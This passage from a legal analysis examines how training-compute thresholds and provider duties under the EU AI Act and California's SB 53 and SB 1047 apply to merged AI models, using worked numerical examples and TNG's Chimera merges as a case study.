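These are good practical reasons, but they don't follow from the principle that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities should count. A teacher's training contributes to its student's capabilities. The exception can also give a lower count to a method that uses more computation. Suppose that, instead of averaging A and B, someone starts with a copy of their base model and trains it to imitate both, spending 10^24 FLOP in all, including the compute for running A and B. The base model's 8×10^24 counts, because the student began with its weights. The fine-tuning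 of A and B doesn't count, because they are now teachers. The total is 9×10^24, below the threshold, while the average of A and B comes to at least 1.07×10^25.

The European Commission applies the exception "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which covers a model trained on its own earlier outputs. The sensible reading is that the provider doesn't add the same training again in that case. A literal reading would remove the model's own training from its total, which can't be right, because the annex also requires providers to include all compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The clause isn't a rule about merging, but it suggests that the Commission didn't want to count one training run twice, which is relevant when merged models share an ancestor.

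### A company that merges its own models

A single company often trains a base model, fine-tunes several copies and averages them. In Section 2.2 of the guidelines, the European Commission treats these steps as part of one model's lifecycle. It notes that developers work in repeated, overlapping steps, including merging and distillation, which make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore starts the lifecycle at the beginning of the large pre-training run. Anything the provider later develops from that run, even after release, belongs to the same model. If somebody else does the merging, different rules apply, and it must be determined who becomes the provider.

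The company then keeps one set of technical documentation and updates it. If the model presents systemic risk, the company must also continuously assess and reduce that risk. The rule also strengthens the case for counting a shared ancestor's compute only once. If the base, A, B and M are all stages of one model, adding A's total to B's would count that model's pre-training twice.

The rule can also give an odd result if the company releases A and B separately and never merges them. If both are stages of the same model, its cumulative compute could already be 1.07×10^25, although neither release benefited from the other's fine-tuning. It makes more sense to apply the general principle and exclude B's fine-tuning from A's total, because it contributed nothing to A's capabilities.

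The company might also merge two models that it pre-trained separately with 6×10^24 FLOP each. The merging rule gives a total of 1.2×10^25 FLOP. But the Commission refers to the start of "the large pre-training run", and here there are two, so it is unclear which model's lifecycle the merged model continues, or whether it continues both.

The AI Office's April draft proposed something closer to a numerical test. Under it, a company's new pre-training run always produced a distinct model. For the systemic-risk duties, other changes produced a distinct model only if they significantly changed the systemic risk. The AI Office would presume that they had if they used more than a third of the threshold, or roughly 3×10^24 FLOP. The fine-tuning of A and B comes to 2.7×10^24 FLOP, so M would have been a new version of the base model. With slightly more fine-tuning, it could have been a distinct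 model with its own documentation and risk assessment. The July guidelines have no such limit for a company's changes to its own model.

### The margin of error

If the base counts once, the Commission's 30% margin is wide enough to affect whether M is found to be above the threshold. The true total is 1.07×10^25, but a provider could honestly estimate 8.3×10^24, which is within the margin because 8.3×10^24 × 1.3 ≈ 1.08×10^25, and would conclude that the model is below the threshold. If the base counts twice, the lowest acceptable estimate is 1.87×10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 1.44×10^25, which is still above the threshold.

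Even careful estimates can differ by this much. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on the hardware and the other on the architecture, the two methods differed by an average factor of about 1.4. They would require providers to report both and compare their geometric mean with the threshold. Estimates of 9×10^24 and 1.26×10^25, for example, have a geometric mean of

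√(9×10^24 × 1.26×10^25) ≈ 1.06×10^25

The Commission lets the provider choose a single method, so a provider with these two results could justify a figure above or below the threshold. The AI Office's April proposal was stricter and would have presumed an approximation valid only if it changed the result by less than 5%.

Merging adds another source of error, because the parents' developers may have estimated the same ancestor's compute differently. Suppose A's developer estimates the base model at 8×10^24 FLOP and B's developer estimates it at 6.5×10^24, a gap within the 30% margin. With fine-tuning of 1.5×10^24 and 1.2×10^24 included, M's total is 1.07×10^25 using the higher estimate and 9.2×10^24 using the lower one. The European Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, but it has no rule for choosing between two estimates made by other people.

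### Notifying the Commission

Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. Recital 112 notes that companies plan large pre-training runs in advance, so the Commission expects a compute estimate before such a run begins. Providers who expect to stay below the threshold should keep monitoring their compute for the rest of the model's life.

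A company that plans from the start to train several branches and merge them can include all the branches in its first estimate. Someone who averages downloaded models has no advance warning, because the averaging quickly raises the highest total in the family from 9.5×10^24 to at least 1.07×10^25 FLOP. If that person is the provider, the two-week notification period starts no later than when the averaging finishes, even though nobody has run a large training job that a regulator might have noticed.

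The notice must state the compute to two significant figures (1.1×10^25 or 1.9×10^25 for M) and describe the method and any approximations. A provider who counts a shared ancestor only once would be wise to say so in the notice, because the Commission could otherwise add the parents' published totals and conclude that the figure is wrong.

### Contesting the presumption

Under Article 52(2), a provider may argue in its notice to the European Commission that the model exceeds the threshold but, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts, and the Commission looks for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that a model above the threshold presents systemic risk. The Commission won't exempt a model because of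 its safeguards, since in its view the risk remains and the provider must continue to manage it.

Whoever merges models is well placed to make this case because the merged model already exists and anyone can test it, whereas a company that notifies before pre-training has only forecasts. The standard also rises as the best models improve. Erben and colleagues estimate that pre-training Meta's Llama 3 405B, a leading open model of 2024, took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and M's 1.07×10^25 is 28% of that. Compute doesn't determine capability, but whoever merged a model in M's position would have a plausible argument.

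The choice between counts also matters here, because the European Commission takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold when it considers such an argument. M exceeds it by 7% if the base counts once and by 87% if the base counts twice, so a provider that added the totals to be safe would weaken its own case.

The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the provider contests the presumption, and end only when the Commission accepts its arguments. Before the Commission rejects them, the provider can see a draft of the decision and respond to it.

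Even if a model's total compute is below the threshold, the Commission can designate it as presenting systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required, and that provider may face a fine. According to the AI Office, fines under these rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

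### What is binding, and what has changed since 2025

Articles 51 and 52 are binding law, and recital 111 helps to interpret them. The merging rule, the distillation exception, the 30% margin and the single lifecycle are the European Commission's interpretation. The Commission states that its guidelines don't bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could therefore ask the Court to adopt the largest-parent count, or to ignore the parents' compute.

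In the meantime, the Commission's view carries considerable weight, because it alone enforces these rules against providers of general-purpose models and will base its decisions on the guidelines. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

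Sources differ on whether the guidelines are final. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the April and July versions, calls the July text final. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) calls it a draft that the Commission would formally adopt after translation into all EU languages. The difference arises because the Commission approved the content of a draft communication, as the title page records. A legal update in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year later. This may be a misprint for 2025, or the Commission may have issued a revised version, so anyone relying on Annex A.1 should check for a revision.

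Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold without a new law, through delegated acts (rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators). The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* still sets the threshold at 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 so that the AI Office can concentrate on the most advanced models. M would then be far below the threshold under every count, but a family of models trained with ten times the compute would raise the same question about its shared ancestor.

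## When the person who merges models becomes the provider under EU law

The AI Act places duties on a model's provider. A merged model's training compute helps determine what those duties are, but not who the provider is. Under Article 3(3), a provider is someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. It is less clear when someone who modifies another company's model counts as a provider. The European Commission calls such a person a downstream modifier. Section 3.2 of its guidelines covers downstream modifiers but does not mention merging.

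The question of whether a person who merges models becomes the provider arises only if they place the merged model on the market, meaning they supply it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company's free upload to a public repository can qualify, but a hobbyist who shares a merge may not be engaged in commercial activity.

### The significant-change test

Under Recital 97, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes a provider. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025) that the Act covers at least some modifiers. The original provider often doesn't know that anyone has modified its model. If only that provider had duties, someone could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech without anyone having to assess the result. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also concludes,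 from Recital 97 and Article 3(3) together, that someone who places a modified model on the market may become a provider.

The Commission accepts this, but only for modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It relies on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product.

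Significant change is hard to measure, so the Commission adds a numerical indicator, the one-third criterion. A modifier should expect to become a provider if the modification takes more than a third as much training compute as the original model. If the original took 9×10^24 FLOP, the modification would have to take more than 3×10^24 FLOP.

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model enough to matter to regulators and to companies that build on it. The modification would probably also use a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright. If the original model presented systemic risk, its provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how so much further training would change that risk. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

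In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office had proposed a fixed limit for the ordinary duties, a third of 10^22 FLOP, whatever the size of the original. The Commission replaced it with a relative one because the same amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. If D_orig is the number of tokens in the original training and D_mod the number in the modification, the formula C ≈ 6PD gives

compute of modification / compute of original = 6P·D_mod / 6P·D_orig = D_mod / D_orig

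The number of parameters, P, cancels out, so in ordinary fine-tuning the modifier meets the criterion by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The draft's fixed limit would have allowed about 150 billion tokens of further training on a model with 3.8 billion parameters, but only 1.5 billion on a model a hundred times larger.

### Applying the one-third criterion to a merge

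This reasoning assumes one original model that the modifier trained on more data. A merge has at least two originals and uses no data, so there is no ratio of tokens to calculate.

Suppose a third party averages models A (9.5×10^24 FLOP) and B (9.2×10^24 FLOP) to make M. If A is the original and M is the modified version, the compute threshold for becoming the provider is a third of A's compute, or about 3.2×10^24 FLOP. Whether the third party meets it depends on what counts as the compute of the modification.

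| Compute attributed to the modification | Amount (10^24 FLOP) | Share of A's compute |
|---|---|---|
| The averaging alone | about 0 | about 0% |
| B's fine-tuning | 1.2 | 13% |
| B's whole training | 9.2 | 97% |

Only B's whole training passes one third.

Counting only the compute used for averaging fits the wording best, because the person who merged the models used no other compute. But then no merge could meet the criterion, even if it averaged two unrelated models and produced one very different from both. Counting all of B's training compute counts too much, because most of it went into producing the base model, which A already contained, so it can't explain any difference between A and M.

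B's fine-tuning is the better measure because it equals the amount by which M's total exceeds A's when each operation counts once (10.7 − 9.5 = 1.2). The same method gives reasonable results in other cases. If someone merges two unrelated models of 6×10^24 FLOP each, the second adds 100% of the first one's compute, well over a third. If the parents are copies of one base, each with 1% of extra fine-tuning, someone would have to merge 35 of them to exceed a third. However, this argument rests on the purpose of the criterion. The annex's rule on merging concerns a model's total compute and doesn't settle how large a modification is.

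The guidelines also don't specify which parent is the original. If it is B, A's fine-tuning comes to 16%. If it is the base model, the two rounds of fine-tuning come to 2.7 / 8 = 33.75%, just over the limit. Using the base model seems artificial for someone who only downloaded A and B. It is more natural if A's developer does the merging, because that developer started from the base, added 1.5×10^24 FLOP of training and then brought in B's 1.2×10^24.

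### When nobody knows the original's compute

If a modifier cannot learn or estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission substitutes a fixed limit. This limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model presents systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22.

A is below 10^25 FLOP, so the lower limit applies unless the Commission has designated A as presenting systemic risk. B's fine-tuning, at 1.2×10^24 FLOP, is 36 times that limit. A person who knows A's total would compare B's fine-tuning with it, get 13%, and conclude that they aren't a provider. Someone who made the same merge without knowing A's total would conclude that they are a provider. Knowing A's total changes the answer only if B's fine-tuning is the compute that counts, because the averaging alone is below both limits and B's whole training is above both.

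The fallback treats the original as if it had used the least compute typical of its class. This is cautious and gives modifiers a reason to find out the true figure. But ordinary general-purpose models range from about 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, so the fallback can understate the original's compute by a factor of up to 100. For A, the true limit is 95 times the substitute.

The fallback limit is also stricter when the original model is less regulated. If A had taken slightly more than 10^25 FLOP to train and presented systemic risk, the fallback limit would have been 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and B's fine-tuning would have been well below it.

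The guidelines refer modifiers to the annex for estimates of the original model's compute, and the annex allows a 30% margin of error. Someone who can estimate A's total only to within a factor of two would therefore seem to need the fallback, even though a rougher estimate could settle the question. B's fine-tuning used less than a third of A's compute if A took more than 3.6×10^24 FLOP, and a modifier may be able to show that A exceeded this figure from its size and test scores. The guidelines provide no fallback for the compute of the modification itself, although B's developer may have published as little as A's.

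### A model above the threshold without a clear provider

Under the annex's merging rule, M's training compute counts as at least 1.07×10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that M has high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. But the person who merged A and B has a share of 0% or 13% under the one-third criterion, which suggests that this person isn't the provider. The developers of A and B placed only their own models on the market and may not know that M exists.

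Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider stays responsible when a modification is too small to create a new model. This could work for a fine-tuned copy whose maker has a contract with that provider. It would make little sense for M, which has two parents from different developers and a base model from a third. None of the three developers would have made a systemic-risk assessment to extend to M, because none of their models exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

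Ordinary fine-tuning can leave the same gap, but only in a narrow range, because an original of X FLOP plus a modification of X/3 exceeds 10^25 only if X is above 7.5×10^24. If only the averaging counts, a merge can exceed the threshold with much smaller parents, such as two unrelated models of 5.1×10^24 FLOP each or ten unrelated models of 1.1×10^24 each.

Under the AI Office's April draft, a modifier in such cases would become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the compute of the original and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or should have known, the original's compute. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the systemic risk, since the original wasn't large enough to require it. Hacker and Holweg welcomed the rule because it would stop companies from avoiding the duties by splitting development among several parties.

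The rule would have covered M if B's fine-tuning counted as part of the modification (9.5 + 1.2 = 10.7), but not if only the averaging counted. Section 3.2 of the July guidelines omits the rule without giving a reason. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis of the Act and the Commission's guidance, lists fine-tuning along the value chain among the issues that may create loopholes.

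One could reply that the one-third criterion is only a sign of significant change, which is the underlying test. A merge that used no compute can still change a model's capabilities. One could also argue that M's systemic risk has changed by the Act's own measure, because the Act presumes high-impact capabilities for M but not for A.

That argument is reasonable but uncertain. M exceeds the threshold by only 7%, which doesn't prove that M can do anything A couldn't. The European Commission also removed the rule that would have made crossing 10^25 decisive. In its FAQ, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original's compute, as if that were the only test. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, gives an example in which a modifier becomes a provider after both crossing one third and materially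 changing the model's generality or risk.

Hacker and Holweg propose making the underlying test easier to apply by keeping the one-third limit and adding a structured check for new risks. A modifier who finds a major new risk would become a provider even below the limit. They cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour broadly and unexpectedly. Their table of techniques runs from prompting to distillation and doesn't include merging, but their reasoning fits merging well because it can change every weight with almost no compute. The Commission hasn't adopted this proposal.

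The Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. But the resulting duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, so if M has no provider, nobody has to comply. Designation for failure to notify also requires a provider.

The ordinary definition in Article 3(3) of the Act gives a better answer, because Section 3.2 of the guidelines deals with changes to an existing model and M doesn't have a single original. If M is a new model, whoever made it and placed it on the market under their own name is its provider under that definition, and the one-third calculation is unnecessary.

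The name M is marketed under may matter even if M counts as a modification. Orrick reads the Blue Guide as making a licensee responsible for a modified model that it markets under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with Article 25, which makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its name on the system. They think a company could avoid this by choosing an invented name that doesn't suggest it helped to develop the model, though it would be odd for that to exempt a company that made the merge.

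Many small open models take more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so if Article 3(3) applied to every merge, a company that averaged two lightly fine-tuned copies of one would become a provider. The Commission evidently wants to avoid this. It makes more sense to keep the one-third criterion for merges of closely related models and to apply the ordinary definition when a merge exceeds 10^25 FLOP or combines unrelated models. A company that releases a model like M under its own name should assume that it is the provider, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the systemic risk that the Act presumes.

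### Repeated modifications

Suppose one company trains A further in four rounds of 10^24 FLOP each. Each round is about 10.5% of A's original compute, but together they come to 42%. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether to add such rounds together, and advises companies to keep a running total. If the rounds were counted separately, anyone could avoid becoming a provider by stopping and restarting a training run.

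The problem is harder if four companies do one round each and pass the model along. Each may treat the version it received as the original, so each company's compute, as a share of that version's total, falls from 10.5% for the first company to 8% for the fourth. The final model has taken 1.35×10^25 FLOP, but no company has come close to a third.

A person can produce the same effect by merging in stages. Suppose A has three relatives, each with 1.2×10^24 FLOP of its own fine-tuning. Merging all three with A at once adds 3.6×10^24 FLOP, which is 38% of A's compute. Merging them one at a time adds 13%, 11% and then 10% of the previous model's compute, even though the final weights would be identical with the right averaging proportions.

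The Commission could prevent this by requiring modifiers to compare the finished model with the last version for which a provider took responsibility. In both examples that version is A, and the total change exceeds a third. The person who made the final change might then have to answer for earlier ones, so the rule would work well only if each modifier passed on a record of their changes.

### The duties of a modifier who becomes a provider

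Under Recital 109, a modifier's ordinary duties are narrower than the original developer's because they cover only the modification. The technical documentation describes what the modifier changed, while the copyright policy and the public summary of training content cover only the data used for the change. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it.

These duties suit fine-tuning better than merging. The person who averaged A and B used no data, so the summary could be empty. If B's fine-tuning counts as part of the modification, the summary should describe B's fine-tuning data, which that person has probably never seen. It would be more useful to know which models were merged, in what proportions, and how the result performed in tests.

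The exemption for open-source models makes the mismatch worse. If M didn't present systemic risk and its maker released it under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and basic information about the model, the maker wouldn't need to appoint a representative or prepare the technical documentation, even though describing the merge is easy. The maker would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and that summary may be impossible to write.

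The duties for systemic risk are much broader. If a modifier becomes the provider of a changed version of a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier has all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The April draft expressly required a new assessment of the whole modified model. The July guidelines drop that sentence, but they apply Recital 109's limit only to the ordinary duties, so the result is probably the same. This passage wouldn't cover M, because neither of its parents presented systemic risk. M's provider would have these duties only because M itself exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

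Original developers could help by supplying information or controlling what others do. Orrick suggests contracts that require licensees to report their modifications and allow audits. Such terms are hard to combine with open release, because a licence that restricts modification loses the open-source exemption unless the restrictions are proportionate safety terms. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) includes an option requiring original developers to prevent fine-tuning above a set amount of compute. That limit wouldn't prevent merging, which uses almost no compute.

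### TNG's Chimera models

TNG Technology Consulting, a company in Munich, has merged some of the largest open models. TNG's model card for its first merge, *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025), gives a release date of 27 April 2025 and lists two parents, R1 and V3-0324, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A successor, R1T2, followed in July with a third DeepSeek parent, R1-0528. Its weights are on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, according to TNG's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025).

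A copy of Hugging Face's model card *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera* describes a 671-billion-parameter model that TNG assembled from parts of three parent models. The card mentions no further training and gives no compute figure for any parent. If only TNG's own training compute counts, its share under the one-third criterion is about zero.

The result of the significant-change test is different for each parent. The table shows scores on AIME-24 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). TNG measured R1T2's scores and took the parents' scores from published results.

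| Model | AIME-24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | 59.4 | 68.4 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| R1-0528 | 91.4 | 81.0 |
| R1T2 (merged) | 82.3 | 77.9 |

R1T2 is far better at mathematics than V3-0324. It is moderately better than R1 and weaker than R1-0528, though TNG reports that it is more than twice as fast as R1-0528. The guidelines don't specify which comparison matters. For systemic risk, the strongest parent seems the right comparison, because DeepSeek had already released that more capable model, so on these scores the merge added more convenience than new danger.

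There is still a good case that TNG is the provider under Article 3(3), because it made the weights, published them and put its own name in the model's title next to DeepSeek's. If so, its ordinary duties include a copyright policy and a training summary for models that DeepSeek trained.

The card's section on the AI Act is addressed to users and doesn't identify a provider or mention training compute. In it, TNG recommends that users in the EU either study the requirements and assess their own compliance or stop using the model there after 1 August 2025. This advice is stricter than the law, because the duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, and using a model doesn't make someone its provider.

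The notice probably wouldn't transfer TNG's responsibility to anyone else. The guidelines allow such a transfer when a developer first supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use on the EU market. In that case, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider. But TNG is in the EU, it had already published the weights there, and the notice permits continued use by anyone who checks the rules.

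TNG also had longer to comply than the notice implies. Under Article 111(3), providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and TNG released R1T2 a month before the cut-off. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) suggested that this transitional rule could solve the lack of guidance on modified models. The rule helps less with new merges because, although it covers an older model throughout its lifecycle, the Commission considers only work done by or for the model's own provider to be part of that lifecycle. If another company merged the same three DeepSeek models in October 2026 and became the provider of the result, its duties would apply immediately, while DeepSeek would still have until August 2027 to comply for the parent models.

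## California's SB 53 and the state laws like it

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It doesn't mention merging, and it imposes duties on "frontier developers" who make "frontier models", two terms that section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code defines separately. A merged model can therefore exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations without the person who merged it having any duties under the act.

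### The two definitions

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model in subdivision (i) as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Because both kinds of operation count, a developer can't lower the total by switching number formats.

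The total "shall include" the computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs) or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, describes this as cumulative compute.

Under subdivision (h), a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power in that training to meet the specifications in subdivision (i). This definition concerns what one person did rather than the model's history, which subdivision (i) covers.

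### Whether merging is a material modification

SB 53 doesn't define "material modifications". Averaging models A and B can change almost every weight in both and alter what the model can do, which is material in the ordinary sense. But courts often limit a general phrase at the end of a list to things of the same kind as the examples before it. The examples here are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are both training, so a court could decide that the phrase doesn't cover averaging, which involves no training.

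Whether a merge counts as a "modification" barely affects the compute total directly, because averaging takes so little compute. It matters more for whether the parents' training counts. If merging modifies a preceding foundation model, that model's original training run clearly counts. If it doesn't, someone could argue that nobody trained the merged model, M, and that M is therefore neither a foundation model nor a frontier model. The Legislature is unlikely to have wanted that, since a laboratory could then avoid its duties by averaging two checkpoints. The parents' training should therefore count either way.

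### One original run and several parents

The phrases "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model" are both singular, so the drafters evidently had in mind a single model that its developer trains and then modifies.

Suppose one laboratory pre-trains a base model with 8×10^25 FLOP, fine-tunes one copy into A with 1.5×10^25 and another into B with 1.2×10^25, and averages them. The base model's pre-training is the original run. Both rounds of fine-tuning came later, and the laboratory applied both to a preceding foundation model, the base. The total is

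(8 + 1.5 + 1.2)×10^25 = 1.07×10^26 FLOP

which exceeds the threshold. This is the each-operation-once count. The singular wording supports it, because there was only one original run and nothing in subdivision (i) suggests adding it twice to reach 1.87×10^26. On a shared ancestor, SB 53 is clearer than the European Commission's guidelines.

The laboratory could reply that the preceding model is A and that B's fine-tuning changed a different copy, so the total is A's 9.5×10^25, below the threshold. But M contains the changes from B's fine-tuning, and the base precedes M just as A does. Subdivision (i) refers to "a" preceding model and doesn't limit this to the most recent one.

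The wording fits a merge of unrelated parent models less well. If the laboratory pre-trains two models from scratch with 6×10^25 FLOP each and merges them, both runs are original and neither modifies the other. A strictly singular reading would count only one run, for a total of 6×10^25 FLOP. But courts usually read the singular as including the plural unless the context suggests otherwise, and "shall include" indicates that the list is a minimum. These points favour counting both runs, for a total of 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

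### When a stranger merges published weights

Now suppose that different organisations trained the base, A and B and published the weights, and that someone unconnected to them averages A and B to make M. M's total then depends on how much of the list in subdivision (i) the words "the developer applies" restrict. If they restrict the whole list, fine-tuning by other people doesn't count, and the total is only 8×10^25. If they restrict only "other material modifications", all the fine-tuning counts and the total is again 1.07×10^26. The grammar allows either reading, but the second seems better, since a model's total shouldn't depend on who did the averaging.

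Under subdivision (h), the stranger has no duties in either case. The table shows who would be a frontier developer if different people made the same merge. Figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Who averages A and B | That person's own training compute | M's total, with all fine-tuning | M's total, with only that person's fine-tuning | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
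| A laboratory that trained the base, A and B | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | Yes |
| A laboratory that trained the base and A | 9.5 | 10.7 | 9.5 | No |
| A company that fine-tuned A from a downloaded base | 1.5 | 10.7 | 9.5 | No |
| A stranger | about 0 | 10.7 | 8 | No |

The laboratory in the second row did 89% of the training that went into M and still has no duties. Subdivision (h) does make the law easy to apply, because people who merge models can rely on their own records and don't have to find out how much compute training the parent models used.

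The EU's one-third criterion can also leave a merged model without a responsible provider, but California's omission looks more deliberate. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature expresses a wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also finds that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

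Companies could try to exploit subdivision (h) by dividing the work. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward a company's total, but not their compute. If a parent company directed one subsidiary to train the base model and another to fine-tune and merge, a court could still find that the parent had initiated all the training. The law would be harder to apply to two independent companies that agreed to train one model each and merge them.

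When a parent model exceeds 10^26 FLOP on its own, its original developer keeps some responsibility. Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that deployment will materially contribute to certain harms, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. A large developer that publishes its model's weights should therefore consider what people could do by merging them, but it doesn't have to publish a new report each time someone else merges them.

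### What the laboratory has to publish

The laboratory that did all the work must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys M. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. If the laboratory and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither version has to state the training compute or name the parent models, so nobody could use the report to check the calculation.

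A laboratory that merges two fine-tuned copies of its own frontier model needs a new report only if the result is a "substantially modified version". SB 53 does not define that phrase, and Mondaq notes that the Illinois law does not either. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description. Capability tests would be a better basis for that decision than the amount of new training, which is always close to zero for a merge.

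### Curl's broader reading

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Curl (2025) concludes that SB 53 seems to require a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to count the compute used to pre-train it. Under this reading, the law covers more companies. Justin Curl is a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology.

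Curl sees a problem with either answer. Airbnb uses Alibaba's open Qwen models extensively. If the base model's compute counts, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. If the base model's compute doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, could fine-tune open models and deploy systems near the frontier with little oversight.

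Subdivisions (h) and (i) separate two questions that Curl treats as one: whether a company is a frontier developer and whether a model is a frontier model. Alibaba hasn't disclosed Qwen's training compute, but suppose that a Qwen model took 2×10^26 FLOP and Airbnb fine-tuned it with another 2×10^24, or 1% more. The resulting model has a total of 2.02×10^26 FLOP, so it is a frontier model. But Airbnb's own training is only 2% of the threshold, so on the ordinary reading of subdivision (h), Airbnb isn't a frontier developer. At the price that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, Airbnb would have spent about $1.4 million on chip rental.

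Curl's reading is possible, but the narrower one fits the findings better and gives more effect to the requirement about what "the person has used". The specifications in subdivision (i) include the rule that adds earlier stages, so one could say that Airbnb's fine-tuning meets them once Qwen's pre-training is added. On that reading, though, the requirement would exclude nobody who had trained a finished frontier model, because every such model meets the specifications by definition. The requirement would keep only a small role for models still in training, through the words "intends to use".

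Law firms have described the scope similarly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers under New York's law, which borrows California's definitions. This reading doesn't settle whether a company that changes a model's weights is a frontier developer.

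If the narrower reading is right, it mostly resolves Curl's worry about Airbnb but not his worry about Cursor. A company like Cursor could deploy a fine-tuned frontier model without any duties under SB 53 until its own training exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Merging would take even less compute, because the company could average two open models that others had already specialised for programming.

Curl proposes counting a model's full compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. This would exempt hobbyists who merge models but cover an AI company that assembled a frontier model from downloaded parts. A consultancy that merges models as a sideline would be a hard case, and Curl acknowledges that the boundary is ambiguous. The Legislature would also have to amend subdivision (h), because a person's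 own compute would be irrelevant under the proposal.

For distillation, Curl suggests the state may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. At present, a student that starts from fresh weights isn't a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count.

### SB 1047 and its rule for derivatives

California came close to enacting an explicit rule on derivative models in 2024. SB 1047, a broader bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, passed the Legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the version of June that year, which had two thresholds for a "covered model":

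- training with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million
- fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations

The term "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies, copies fine-tuned with less than the second amount, and copies whose capabilities someone had changed by means other than fine-tuning. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data".

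Merging uses no data, so it fell outside that definition and could produce only a derivative. Suppose a base model took 2×10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, and two companies fine-tuned copies of it with 1.5×10^25 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP. Both copies would have been derivatives, and so would a model made by averaging their weights. The person who averaged them wouldn't have been a "developer", because a developer had to do enough training or fine-tuning to meet one of the thresholds.

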